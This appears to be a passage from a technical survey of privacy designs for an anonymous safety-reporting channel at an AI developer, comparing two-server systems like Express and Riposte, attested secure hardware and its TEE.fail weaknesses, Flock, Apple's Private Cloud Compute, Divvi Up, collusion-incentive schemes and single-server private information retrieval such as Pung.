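The best argument for running both servers inside one organisation is that different people can manage them. Each server holds only half of every message, so as long as neither manager can get into the other's server, an administrator who is curious about who has been complaining can't read a report or see where it went. Neither can an intruder who breaks into one server, or someone who finds a lost backup of it.

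Some companies pay for this kind of protection. Dauterman and colleagues surveyed financial custody firms, which look after customers' cryptocurrency, and found that many split each customer's signing key across several hardware security modules, which are devices built to guard keys. The modules sign transactions jointly without any of them ever holding the whole key, so a thief who compromises one module can't take the money.

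The same arrangement could plausibly protect the engineer from a single snooping administrator. It works less well if someone in the safety office helps that administrator, because one Express server's connection records and access to the mailbox are enough for the timing attack. It also fails if both servers send their full logs to one central monitoring system, or if a senior administrator can reset the passwords for both.

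The comparison with custody firms also fails because the incentives differ. A custody firm wants to keep thieves out as much as its customers do, since it would suffer from a theft. An AI developer might want to know who reported it, and its executives could tell both administrators to hand over their logs. Either administrator could refuse or tell someone, which is a real obstacle to a secret investigation, but both work for the company they would be defying.

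An internal split could therefore justify a promise that no single administrator can identify a reporter, but not a promise that the company can't. The first promise is worth having if the engineer mainly fears hackers or a nosy colleague in IT, but if she fears her employer, she still has to rely on the employer's policy, as she would with an ordinary hotline.

Even the weaker promise is hard for staff to check. Dauterman and colleagues found that the custody firms' systems were secure only if the firm had been honest when it set them up, because one company installed and maintained all the hardware and customers couldn't inspect it. A firm could lock itself out of the machines afterwards to protect against a later compromise, but then it couldn't fix bugs or install updates. A developer that ran both servers would face the same choice. Its staff would have to trust that it had set up the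 servers honestly, unless the machines could provide attestation, a signed statement from secure hardware about which program it is running.

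## Attested hardware and public logs in place of a second organisation

A company that runs both servers of a reporting channel could try to give up its ability to look inside them by running each one in secure hardware, a protected part of a processor that shields a program and its data even from the machine's administrator. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that this separates the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. The chip's maker, such as Intel or AMD, secures it, so the engineer would be trusting the maker's engineering as well as her employer's promises.

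In 2022 Dauterman and colleagues proposed using attested hardware to let one organisation build a system whose parts fail independently. They name Riposte and Express among the many designs that assume somebody will supply servers that don't collude.

### Why two cloud accounts don't count

Renting one server from each of two cloud providers would protect the engineer from a snooping provider, but not from an employer that paid for both accounts. *Flock* (Kaviani, Tan and colleagues, 2024) treats different clouds as different trust domains, since each has its own data centres and administrators. But the customer who rents both servers still controls both, as with the backed-up keys.

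Handing one server to another organisation would solve this, but Dauterman and colleagues describe the coordination as slow and expensive. They therefore aim for the weaker goal of letting users check that the developer set the system up properly, rather than guaranteeing that it did.

The idea comes from certificate transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The logs let other people notice a bad certificate, but they don't stop a certificate authority from issuing one.

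### What the sender's software checks

The developer publishes the program's source code so that anyone can compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes. To produce an attestation, the secure hardware in each server computes the hash of the program it is running and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's maker.

Before sending anything, the engineer's software requests an attestation from each server. It checks the signatures, then confirms that both fingerprints match the published code. She doesn't have to read the code herself, as long as someone competent has read it and found nothing that saves secret shares or passes them on.

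The software also requests a log of every version that has run on each server. The log is append-only, meaning the server can add entries but can't change or delete them. Dauterman and colleagues build it as a hash chain, in which each entry depends on the one before, so altering an old entry would change every later one. Each server's hardware keeps its own copy, and the engineer's software compares the copies, so one accurate copy is enough to expose a false one.

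If all the servers used the same kind of chip, one flaw could compromise them all. Dauterman and colleagues therefore want each trust domain to use hardware from a different maker. They also allow the developer to run one server without secure hardware. In Express, the engineer's privacy would then depend on a single chip. If the two Express servers used secure hardware from different makers, an attacker would have to defeat both chips. Only a few companies make this hardware, so a system with many servers would have to use some makers more than once.

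Secure hardware also generally hides the contents of a program's memory but not which parts the program uses. In a messaging system, that could reveal which mailbox is being accessed. Dauterman and colleagues leave this problem to application developers. Express probably avoids it for writes, since its servers process every mailbox for every write.

### Updating the code

The simplest version of the scheme permanently seals the program into the hardware, which prevents later tampering but also any bug fixes.

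To allow updates, Dauterman and colleagues instead seal in a small general-purpose framework and the developer's public key. The framework accepts new code only if the developer has signed it. Before running the code, it notifies users of the coming update and gives them the new fingerprint, which also goes into the log. It then runs the code inside a sandbox, a software enclosure that the code can't reach out of, so a malicious update can't suppress the notice or erase its log entry.

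Dauterman and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro, Amazon's version of secure hardware, and ran it on one 16-core Amazon machine. They tested it with a signing service in which each server holds a share of a key and produces its share of a signature. Producing one signature share took 10.2 milliseconds normally, 14.9 in the sandbox, and 15.8 in the sandbox inside Nitro. The total increase was about 55%, most of it from the sandbox. They measured this slowdown on one maker's hardware in one cloud, so the test couldn't show whether different makers' chips fail independently. An Express server also does far more work per request, so its overhead could be quite different.

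Three of the same researchers later worked with the messaging service Signal on a backup system that splits each user's secret across secure hardware from three makers, in three different clouds (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024, *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*). Signal operates the whole system. Recovering a key took 365 milliseconds, and the system cost a quarter of a cent per user per year. Part of it had already reached millions of users when the paper was published.

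### Detection comes too late for some reporters

The framework lets users detect a server that runs the wrong code and gives them proof they can show to others, but it doesn't stop the developer from running that code. Detection after the fact works fairly well for certificate authorities, which have a reputation to protect. A reporter, though, can't take her report back if she later learns that the code was recording secret shares when she sent it.

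The advance notice of updates helps with this, because she can hold off when she sees one. But the notice contains only a fingerprint, so she won't know whether the new code is safe until somebody has studied it.

Dauterman and colleagues don't try to defend against bugs or backdoors in the published code, and if every server runs the same program, a single bug can expose them all. Outsiders can gain some confidence by reading the code, but ruling out shared bugs would take separately written versions or a formal proof of correctness. The researchers also say they can offer "only limited protection" when the developer is the attacker and can push updates, because a developer can write backdoors that are very hard to spot. For highly sensitive applications, they suggest that the developer consider giving up the power to update.

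A reporting channel inside an AI company is close to the framework's worst case, since the engineer mainly fears the organisation that writes the code. The framework seems better suited to a company that is honest now and wants to restrain its future management. Such a company could publish the code, invite outsiders to examine it and then disable updates.

Attestation also covers only what happens inside the servers. However good the hardware was, the developer would still see which computers connected and when, so its safety office could use the timing attack on Express. Attestation would help Riposte more, because Riposte's rounds prevent that attack.

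### Flock: servers in the users' own accounts

Kaviani and colleagues don't want to depend on secure hardware at all. They argue that a provider with full control of its machines could exploit hardware flaws to reach the secrets inside. Their system, Flock, changes who sets up the servers.

Suppose a user wants to back up a secret key in three shares. Her software opens an account in her name with each of two cloud providers and installs a small server in each account. The application's provider runs the third server. No company controls more than one server, and the secret stays safe unless an attacker gets into all three. The software fills in the registration forms, and she types in the codes sent by text or e-mail. The cloud servers run only when she needs them, so she doesn't pay for idle machines.

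Kaviani and colleagues compared Flock with three permanent servers at Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Averaged over five kinds of cryptographic task, Flock took 1.05 times as long. Its cost depended on how busy the permanent servers would have been:

| Load on the permanent servers | Flock's cloud cost in comparison |
|---|---|
| Full | 2.27 times as much |
| Half | 23% more |
| Up to a fifth | Less, on average |

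These figures exclude what a provider would otherwise spend on finding and paying partner organisations. Setting up a user's server took about 16 seconds per cloud, and waking an idle one took one or two seconds.

One task was two-server private information retrieval using distributed point functions. With 1,024 records of 128 bytes, a private read took 170 milliseconds in Flock. The permanent servers took 227 milliseconds when they fetched the database from cloud storage and 35 milliseconds when they kept it in memory.

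Flock requires that each computation use only public data or a single user's data. Private reading meets this requirement because the database is public and the only secret is one user's query. Express's table of mailboxes doesn't seem to meet it, since the table mixes writes from many senders. Giving each sender her own pair of servers would remove her anonymity, because she would have no other senders to hide among.

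Users also still have to trust the application's author. Kaviani and colleagues assume that the software on the user's device is open source, scrutinised by outsiders, and uncompromised. In their tests, the provider stored the ready-made server programs that the users' accounts ran, so a dishonest provider could presumably put the same leak in all of them.

The provider also pays for the users' cloud accounts, and Kaviani and colleagues acknowledge that this might let it gain access to them, for instance by calling the cloud company's support staff. They suggest payment cards with a spending limit as a workaround. If an AI developer offered its staff a service like Flock, it would both write the software and pay for the accounts.

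### When the operator owns the machine

Dauterman and colleagues' proposal depends more heavily on the hardware. In 2025 researchers published several attacks that let someone with physical access to a server defeat the hardware's protections. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that two earlier attacks, Wiretap and Battering RAM, affected third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory. A later attack, also called TEE.fail, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extended the problem to newer machines with DDR5 memory. Intel lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected.

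SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail can also extract secret keys from AMD's equivalent technology, SEV-SNP, and obtain attestation keys that undermine Nvidia's protection for programs running on its graphics processors.

Stolen attestation keys are especially damaging here because the engineer's software could receive a valid signature from a machine that provides no protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the TEE.fail attack produced a forged Intel attestation with nonsensical fingerprints, which passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

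No fix appears to be coming soon. Intel classes physical attacks of this kind as out of scope, meaning it never promised to prevent them. The forum post reports that AMD takes the same position, and SC Media reports that neither company plans to issue mitigations. The flaw is in how the processors encrypt memory, so a real fix needs new hardware. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) concludes that waiting for such a fix isn't realistic as of 2026.

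An attacker can compromise some chips without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the root secret behind their attestation keys.

These results weaken the case for combining hardware from different makers. Dauterman and colleagues hoped that such hardware would fail separately, but TEE.fail defeats both Intel's and AMD's. Combining makers still helps against flaws that affect a single product, such as the one in EPYC Milan.

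How much the physical attacks matter depends on who controls access to the machine. If a developer rents servers in a cloud provider's guarded data centre, it can't easily get at them without the provider's help. If it runs the reporting channel in its own building, it can open the machines itself. A developer that is also a cloud provider, as Google is, would control access to the servers even if it ran the channel in its own cloud.

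An attestation doesn't reveal which of these situations applies. Sakurai explains that it proves what code is running but not where. Sakurai proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for each chip it manages, so that users can tell its machines from an impostor's. Intel has proposed something similar. This helps users who trust the organisation and fear outsiders. But Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. The engineer fears her employer, which has that access, and a certificate would only confirm that her employer manages the server.

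Sakurai also describes the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations that jointly keep an append-only register of where particular chips are. Its members may have to visit a machine in person before they list it, and new entries need a majority vote. The register would give the engineer better evidence, but it relies on other organisations, which the secure hardware was meant to make unnecessary. Renting from an independent cloud also relies on another organisation, since the provider must refuse to help its customer open the machine.

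### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already runs a very large service, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), that relies on attestation and a public log. PCC handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop, such as summarising a long e-mail. Apple promises that the servers use each request only to answer it and then keep nothing.

*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) explains that a device using Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) checks the server's attestation and confirms that its software release is in an append-only log before sending the key that unlocks the request. Apple also publishes the finished programs and gives researchers an environment to run them in. In a statement announcing PCC, quoted by 9to5Mac, Apple called this "an enforceable guarantee" because devices refuse to send data to servers running unlisted software.

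PCC originally ran only on Apple's own chips. In June 2026 Apple extended it to Google's data centres, using processors from Intel and Nvidia and a Google security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware involved. For any component that could leak user data, hardware from at least two independent makers must back the attestation, much as Dauterman and colleagues recommended. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer. It also keeps complete control of the software, so it still writes the code for both the servers and the devices that check them. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* points out that adding makers also adds firmware, attestation systems and supply chains that users have to trust.

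Outsiders have checked some of Apple's claims. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) examined the software on Apple devices and ran experiments against the live service. They found that the devices do use the PCC protocol and that answers didn't depend on a user's earlier requests. One would expect the second result if the servers keep nothing, but a server could also store requests without letting them affect its answers.

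The programs couldn't be matched to their source code because Apple has published only part of the source and doesn't offer reproducible builds, which would let anyone compile the source and get exactly the same program. Attestation proves that a server runs a particular published program, but without the source it is much harder to work out everything that program does.

The live service also behaved differently from Apple's published material. It skipped a signature check that appears in the public source code, and it accepted access tokens more than once, though they were meant to be single-use. The tokens also contained a value that could link one user's requests to each other, although Apple gives everything needed to make that link only to the server handling the request. Dittmar and colleagues reported these problems to Apple, which clarified its documentation but did not change the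 protocol or the checks.

None of these flaws exposed what anyone had asked. But researchers had to find the missing check by experimenting on the live service, because an attestation doesn't show whether a program matches its documentation. Apple also commissions independent examinations of PCC and publishes the reports. In the latest, which covers a period ending in April 2026, the examiners found that the controls they examined had worked effectively. A reporting channel for a few thousand staff would probably attract much less scrutiny than a service with hundreds of millions of users.

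Although Apple designs its own chips, it relies on a second organisation rather than attestation to hide who sent a request. Each request passes through a relay run by another company, which sees the user's network address but can't decrypt the request, while Apple's servers decrypt it without seeing the address. Dittmar and colleagues note that this works only as long as Apple and the relay's operator don't exchange network addresses.

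## Putting the second server under a separate organisation

Apple's relay is one of several working services in which a second organisation holds part of the information needed to identify someone. Most of the others collect statistics, which is easier than delivering a whistleblower's report, but they are the best evidence of what a second operator does and how much work it takes to add one.

### Two operators in practice

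Express borrowed its audit proofs from Prio, a private statistics system. Suppose a browser maker wants to know how many of three users had a crash, and the true answers are 1, 0 and 1. Each browser splits its answer into two shares, as in the earlier writing example, and sends one to each server. Modulo 101, server A's shares of 23, 88 and 41 add up to 51, server B's shares of 79, 13 and 61 add up to 52, and the two totals add up to 2. The browser maker learns that two users had a crash, but neither server learns which two.

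The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the US non-profit that runs the free website certificate service Let's Encrypt, built a Prio service to measure how well phone apps were warning people about exposure to Covid-19. It began work in the summer of 2020 and had the service running by the end of the year. ISRG ran one server, the US National Institutes of Health ran the other, and public health authorities received the totals. The service had handled more than 12 billion measurements by the time ISRG renamed it Divvi Up.

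The exposure apps have since closed, but as of August 2026 Divvi Up still offered to run one server for organisations that want statistics about their users. The customer can run the second server or find another provider. Mozilla, whose Firefox browser joined in October 2023, runs the second server itself and also receives the results. In 2024 Divvi Up also listed Horizontal, which works with human rights defenders, and Tinfoil, which uses its own version of the software.

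The second operator's routine work is modest. It keeps a server running, helps check that each submission is valid, and adds up the shares it receives. Getting two organisations to run compatible software took a long time. ISRG began building the general version of the service in mid-2021, and *Preparing for Our First Subscribers & New Funding* (Aas, 2023) describes it as still getting ready for subscribers two years later. By then it was running two drafts of its protocol and planning to move to a third.

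*The Distributed Aggregation Protocol* (Geoghegan, 2024) explains that servers run by different teams, possibly with different software, need a detailed common specification. Work on the specification for this protocol began in early 2021. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, had planned to submit it for approval by December 2023, but in October 2026 it was still a draft, numbered 20. A reporting channel for one company wouldn't need an internet standard, since both operators could install the same open-source program, though both servers would then have the same bugs.

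Other services divide knowledge between two organisations without using secret shares. Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, supports oblivious HTTP, in which a relay like Apple's passes encrypted requests to a gateway that decrypts them. Oblivious DNS does the same for website address lookups. The proxy's operator can tell who is asking, and the resolver's operator can tell which site they want. http.dev's *Oblivious HTTP* says that the relay and the gateway have to be run by separate organisations that don't collude.

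Cloudflare's relay is in closed beta, and in October 2026 Cloudflare (2026) announced a closed beta of a gateway. If a service used both, one company would run both servers.

Divvi Up now supports oblivious HTTP too, but its engineers noticed that people can reveal information about themselves before they send anything, because their software first has to fetch encryption keys. If each survey has its own keys, fetching them reveals an interest in that survey. Using the same keys for every survey fixes this, but the servers can still see who fetched them. A reporting channel would expose people who were about to file a report if they were the only ones who fetched its keys.

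### What the IETF draft requires

Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues (2026) set out the protocol behind Divvi Up in *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*. They say it provides privacy "only if at least one Aggregator honestly follows the protocol", where an aggregator is one of the two servers. They also warn that the two aggregators together can defeat an individual's privacy, "purposefully or accidentally", by sharing unencrypted shares.

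The draft also says that operators should avoid common dependencies that "would enable a single vendor to reassemble measurements", such as two servers that store unencrypted shares with the same cloud company. This "should" is only advice, because IETF documents put the word in capitals when it is a formal recommendation, as this draft does when it tells operators to refuse tasks that cover too few people. Giving both servers a single owner would go badly against the advice, because the owner could reassemble the measurements without a vendor's help.

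Mozilla can safely be both an operator and the recipient because the protocol is designed so that an attacker who controls one server, some of the users and the party that collects the results should learn only the total. Each server enforces a minimum group size before it releases its part of a total, so an honest second operator can stop the first from getting a total for just one person.

A reporting channel can't use this protection, since a safety report is only useful if somebody reads it individually.

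### Two rival newspapers

Eskandarian and colleagues chose to use a small number of operators. All else being equal, they would prefer to spread trust over more organisations, but they see a trade-off between many lightly vetted operators and a few heavily vetted ones. Their example pair, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*, is heavily vetted. Using two operators also makes Express easy to block, because nobody on a network that cuts off either server can use it. They therefore advise against using it in countries that block major news sites. An employer could also block either server on its office network.

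Rivalry supports the non-collusion assumption because each newspaper could gain by exposing the other. If the *Journal* asked for the *Post*'s logs, the *Post* would have a damaging story about a competitor. But rivals sometimes want to learn the same secret, and they sometimes merge, which would put both servers under one operator without changing any of the software.

Newspapers also have reputations to protect, since sources avoid a paper that exposes people. But this only discourages collusion that somebody is likely to discover.

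A contract can forbid the operators to share records and set a penalty if they do. But the reporter it protects usually isn't a party to it, and if she suspects a breach, she can't easily complain without giving her name. A contract also doesn't override a court order.

All of this makes collusion less likely, and perhaps very unlikely if the operators are two well-known newspapers. But a sender still can't check that the operators have kept their records apart.

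### Paying servers to inform on each other

Some cryptographers have tried to replace such informal reasons with payments. *Private Aggregate Queries to Untrusted Databases* (2024) states that using multi-server private information retrieval (PIR) in practice requires a guarantee against collusion, and cites several schemes that treat collusion as a game. Gong and colleagues' scheme is detailed enough to test against a reporting channel.

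Its players are a user and a large pool of servers with identical copies of a database. Each query goes to a few servers picked at random. Gong and colleagues assume that none of the servers is honest. Most do whatever pays best, and a limited number misbehave whatever it costs them. A program on the Ethereum blockchain holds everyone's deposits and handles the payments:

- The user pays a fee to each server that answers.
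- A server that another colluder successfully reports loses its fee and pays a penalty.
- The first colluder to report the others can earn a reward.
- A server that makes a false report pays a fine.

The program also needs evidence, because the collusion happens out of sight. For every real query, the user's software makes a second query for a random record and posts commitments to both on the blockchain in shuffled order. A commitment hides its contents but prevents anyone from changing them later. The servers also post commitments to their answers.

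A colluder who wants to inform on the others submits the calculation the group made, its own input and the result. The accused servers then have to open their envelopes. They pay the penalty if they don't respond in time or if the envelopes' contents produce the same result.

The random query makes it riskier to falsely report collusion. A server that already suspects what the user wants might claim it learned this by colluding, but it can't tell which of the two queries is real. Gong and colleagues calculate that such a lie can still succeed three times in four, so the fine for false reports has to be more than three times the reward.

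In one of their examples, the secret is worth 100 to each server that learns it. Every query goes to two servers, the fee is 1, the penalty is 200 and the reward is 0.99. If the two servers pool their queries truthfully, whichever reports first keeps the secret and collects the reward, while the other pays 200. Both will therefore race to report, and on average each ends up with

100 − (200 − 0.99)/2 ≈ 0.5.

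That is less than the fee of 1 for simply answering the query. Each server's operator can predict this, so it either refuses to collude or gives its partner false information. Gong and colleagues prove that for a single query these are the only subgame perfect equilibria, meaning outcomes in which every player follows the strategy that pays it best from each point in the game onward.

### Why the pool has to be large

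Server operators who expect to work together again have a reason not to report collusion, because an operator that informs on its partner collects one reward but loses every later chance to collude with it. Gong and colleagues compare this with neighbours who settle disputes by informal rules because they will keep living next to each other.

Their remedy is to have far more servers than any query needs, so that the same two rarely meet. The reward for reporting must exceed

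δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − q) × V,

where V is the value of the secret and δ is how much a server values income from the next round compared with this one. When queries go to two servers, q is the chance that a server's next partner isn't the one it reported. With 10,000 servers, a secret worth 100 and δ = 0.99, the reward has to be about 0.99.

If there are only two servers, they always meet again, so q is 0 and the reward has to exceed 9,900. The fee must be larger than the reward so that users can't profit by helping one server frame the other. The user would therefore have to pay each server more than 9,900 per query to protect a secret worth 100.

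Gong and colleagues propose getting around this for small groups by replacing all the servers at set intervals. If everyone knows when a group's service ends, there is no future collusion to protect in the last round, and the same reasoning then works backwards through the earlier rounds.

Running the scheme is fairly cheap:

| Step | Measured cost on Ethereum |
|---|---|
| Setting up the program, once | $8.63 |
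| Posting a query | $0.74 |
| Submitting one server's answer | $0.18 |
| Making an accusation | $0.41 |
| Checking evidence from a general calculation | $0.51 |
| Checking it without revealing the user's secret | $4.20 |

The last row is for pools that include malicious servers. A malicious server might otherwise make a false accusation just to force the evidence to be revealed, accepting the loss of money in exchange for the secret.

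### One owner playing both sides

If one AI developer owns both servers, with the same payments as in the example, it earns 2 in fees by keeping the two queries apart and 102 by combining them and saying nothing. It would never inform on itself, because that would bring in 0.99 and cost 200. Since the program acts only on reports, the owner would never have to pay the penalty, so raising it wouldn't help.

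A large pool of servers offers some protection against a single owner, because the owner rarely gets both halves of a query. Someone with two servers out of 10,000 would receive both halves about once in 50 million queries, and someone with 1,000 would receive both about once in a hundred. Express has only two servers, so an owner of both gets both halves every time.

Gong and colleagues also study how large a group of mutually trusting servers would grow. If the total value of a secret doesn't rise as more servers learn it, and each query goes to two servers, there is no incentive for the group to grow beyond two. That limit is reassuring in a pool of thousands, but Express has only two servers, so a group of two would include them both.

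The scheme would fit a reporting channel poorly even if the servers had separate owners. Gong and colleagues say their analysis extends to other systems in which every share is needed to learn the secret, which should include Express's writes. But someone has to set an upper limit on the secret's value. A developer in a lawsuit might value a reporter's name at millions of dollars, and if the fee were small, each server would have to deposit about twice that value. A developer that wanted the name at any price would count as malicious, and the incentives work only if at least two of the servers that receive a query are not malicious.

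Users also have to put down a deposit and publicly post a signed message for every query. An investor may not mind, but for the engineer this would create a new record that somebody had used the channel. A server that has left the pool can also sell any data it kept. Gong and colleagues suggest holding back its deposit for a set period, but treat sales after that as out of scope.

### Three pairs of operators

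For any pair of operators, these sources suggest asking whether one could force or pay the other to hand over its records, whether either would gain by exposing the other, and whether they share a supplier. For Express, it also matters whether an operator is the recipient.

| Operators | Who could compel whom | Who might pay whom | Is an operator also the recipient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and regulator | The regulator could demand the developer's records | The developer might pay fines or regulatory fees | Yes, if either one reads the reports |
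| Developer and independent charity | Neither directly, though a court could order both | The developer might pay the charity fees or donations | Yes, if the developer's safety office reads the reports |
| Two outside bodies | Neither directly, though a court could order both | The developer or regulator might fund both | No, unless one of them also reads the reports |

A developer and a regulator have the clearest conflict of interest. If the developer asked for the regulator's logs, the regulator would have strong reasons to refuse and to investigate the request. The developer also has no authority over the regulator, although it might seek the logs through a court. But the regulator may be able to compel the developer to hand over its half and then combine the two. This pair would therefore protect the engineer better from her employer than from the government, which is probably the right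 priority for most safety reports.

With separate organisations, one of the operators will usually be the recipient, which allows the timing attack on Express. Riposte's rounds would prevent this attack, but its fast version needs three servers. One of the two organisations would have to run two of them, and could then identify senders. Eskandarian and colleagues describe a modified Riposte board that avoids this problem because it needs only two servers, but they propose it only for passing on mailbox addresses.

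Pairing the developer with a charity is closest to what Mozilla and ISRG do. A charity like ISRG has little use for a reporter's name, and a scandal could damage its other projects, including Let's Encrypt. The weakness is that ISRG relies on outside funders. In April 2023, Divvi Up announced support from the Internet Society Foundation and from Meta, which is also an AI developer. Nothing suggests that Meta's money bought any influence over Divvi Up. But if ISRG ran the second server for Meta's staff, one of its funders would also be the company with the strongest motive to ask for its logs. A charity with many donors could refuse more easily than one that depended on a single contract.

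If the developer ran one Express server and its safety office read the reports, a charity running the other server could not stop the timing attack, even if it always refused to cooperate with the developer.

If two outside bodies, such as a charity and a university, each run one server, the developer has neither half of the message. If the developer's safety office reads the reports, the developer can still see when one arrives, but it can't see who connected to the servers unless the engineer writes from the office network. To get the logs, it would have to persuade both bodies or obtain court orders against both, which is harder if they are in different countries.

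These advantages depend on the two bodies being independent in practice. If both rented storage from the same cloud company and left their shares unencrypted, they would have the arrangement that Geoghegan and colleagues warn about. Both might also depend on the developer for money. A developer that chose and paid both operators couldn't read their logs, but if one refused to cooperate, the developer could replace it with a more willing operator.

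## Systems that need no second server: Pung and the Guardian's Secure Messaging

An independent second operator is hard to find and may be hard to keep, so some designers have tried to do without one. Pung, a research system from 2016, doesn't require users to trust its servers, because its encryption lets them retrieve records without revealing to the server which ones. Secure Messaging, which the *Guardian* launched in 2025, hides sources among the readers of its news app, but sources have to trust the newspaper. Neither system would protect an engineer whose employer both ran the servers and read the reports.

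### Private retrieval from one server

In the earlier two-server example, the reader's two lists combined into the row 00100000, with a 1 at the record she wanted. With a single server, her software encrypts each of the row's eight digits separately instead of splitting the row, using a key that never leaves her computer. The encryption is randomised, so the seven encrypted zeros all look different, and the server can't pick out the encrypted 1.

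The encryption also has to be additively homomorphic, which means that anyone can add encrypted numbers, or multiply them by ordinary ones, without decrypting them. The server multiplies each encrypted digit by the matching record and adds up the results. The records were 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, so, writing E(x) for an encryption of x, the server calculates

1·E(0) + 0·E(0) + 1·E(1) + 1·E(0) + 0·E(0) + 0·E(0) + 1·E(0) + 0·E(0) = E(1).

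The reader decrypts the answer and gets 1, the value of record 3. The server can't read the answer either. Kim (2026) points out in *High-Throughput Private Information Retrieval with on-CPU Accelerators* that the server still has to process every record for every query.

Privacy here depends only on how hard the encryption is to break. An operator who could break it would find the 1 immediately. But the operator gains nothing by running more servers, because there is no second share.

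### How Pung delivers a message

Angel and Setty's *Unobservable communication over fully untrusted infrastructure* describes Pung, a messaging system built on this kind of retrieval. Pung hides whether two honest users are writing to each other, even from an attacker who controls all the servers, the whole network and any number of other users.

The servers store each message under a label, a 256-bit number that serves as a mailbox address for one round. The two correspondents must already share a secret. Their software turns it into two keys, one for encrypting messages and one for making labels:

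label = PRF(label key, round number, recipient's identifier).

PRF stands for pseudorandom function, a keyed scrambling function whose output looks random to anyone without the key. Both correspondents can compute the label for any round, but the servers see only a new random-looking number each time.

In the basic version, every user's software sends and fetches exactly one message in each round. If the user has nothing to send, the software sends random text under a random label, and if the user expects nothing, it fetches from a random label. Every user's activity therefore looks the same from the servers. The servers control when each round starts, so a malicious operator can disrupt the service, but this doesn't reveal who is talking to whom.

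The recipient's software has the label of the message to be fetched but not its position in the servers' table, which the retrieval method requires. For a small table, the servers can send everyone the list of labels. For a large one, they arrange the messages in a binary search tree, with smaller labels to the left and larger ones to the right. The software privately fetches the top entry, compares labels, goes left or right, and repeats this down to the bottom. If it finds the message early, it makes dummy fetches at the remaining levels so that nobody can tell where it stopped. A million messages take 20 levels. Each level is a separate database, so the servers still process each message only once per search.

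### Fetching several messages together

When a recipient wants two messages, Pung uses a technique called a batch code, which takes less computation than running the whole procedure twice. The servers split the table into two halves and make a third table by XORing the matching entries of the halves. The recipient's software always fetches one entry from each of the three tables.

If the two messages are in different halves, the client fetches them directly and ignores the answer from the XOR table. If both are in the first half, it fetches one directly. To get the other, it fetches the matching entries from the second half and the XOR table, then XORs them. The three tables together are 1.5 times the size of the original, so this takes 25% less work than going through the original twice.

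Splitting each table again in the same way gives nine tables and room for four messages. But the number of answers rises so quickly that for 128 messages, a user would download 17 times as many entries as in 128 separate fetches.

Angel and Setty therefore use batch codes only for small groups. They first divide the messages into buckets by label. They also store every message under two labels, so a recipient with too many messages in one bucket can fetch some of them from another. Occasionally a few messages still don't fit, and the recipient has to try again in the next round.

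### What Pung cost

On four 16-core cloud machines, Pung handled 135,000 messages a minute with 32,000 active users. Angel and Setty ran 512 real clients and had the servers simulate the rest. With a million messages stored and the servers otherwise idle, sending one message and fetching another took up to 1.3 seconds. Fetching 128 took 36.2 seconds. All the machines were in one data centre, so these times exclude wider network delays, which would matter for a search with 20 steps.

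The main burden on users was bandwidth. With 262,000 messages stored, sending one message and fetching one used between 3.8 and 11 megabytes, depending on the message size. Every user needed this much bandwidth in every round, even with no message to send.

In 2021 Eskandarian and colleagues compared Pung with Express. With a million users, a Pung client used over 7,000 times as much data as an Express client. Since Express used about 5 kilobytes per message, Pung must have used more than 35 megabytes. At the time, doing without a second server meant using that much more data. Private retrieval from a single server has since become much more efficient, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

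### Cheaper retrieval since Pung

SealPIR (2018), an early improvement, shrank the query to one or a few ciphertexts that the server expands into a full row. SimplePIR (2023) made the server much faster, but each user first had to download a digest of the database, called a hint. *InsPIRe* (Mahdavi) puts the size of such hints at 10 to 100 times the data exchanged in a single query. *ZipPIR* (Mahdavi, Diaa and Kerschbaum) adds that hints are especially awkward when the database keeps changing, as a table of messages does.

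InsPIRe and several later schemes need no hint. *From Lattices to Tensor Cores* (Sabhnani and Wu, 2026) presents one called SandwichPIR, which runs mostly on the parts of graphics processors (GPUs) designed for machine learning. It answers one query to a 4-gigabyte database in 8.2 milliseconds and exchanges 688 kilobytes with the user. Pung's retrieval method took 143 milliseconds and exchanged about 2.4 megabytes for a 32-megabyte table, though on much older hardware without a GPU.

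Other recent work has made single-server retrieval faster on several kinds of hardware. *VIPIR* (2026) handles a 64-gigabyte database on one high-end GPU. Kim's system, AltoPIR, uses the small matrix units inside recent server processors and needs no GPU.

| Source | Hardware | Database | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angel and Setty | 16-core Intel machine | 32 MB | One query in 143 ms |
| Sabhnani and Wu | One Nvidia L40S GPU | 4 GB | 128 queries in 21 ms |
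| Sabhnani and Wu | Eight GPUs | 256 GB | 128 queries in 119 ms |
| *VIPIR* | Nvidia H100 NVL GPU | 64 GB | One query in 28.3 ms |
| Kim | Server processor with matrix units | 1–64 GB | 24 to 50 times the throughput of the fastest earlier processor-based system |

A single-server service no longer has to be slower. *IVE* (2025) describes a custom chip for single-server retrieval that would handle, on average, 5 times as many queries per second as one earlier GPU system and 74 times as many as another, both of which needed several servers. Some of that advantage comes from using a specialised chip instead of general-purpose GPUs, and Kim notes that today's servers don't have such chips.

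Using two servers still saves a lot of bandwidth. The two-server query described earlier took about 2,500 bits per server for 33 million records, while a SandwichPIR user exchanges 688 kilobytes to get a 32-kilobyte record.

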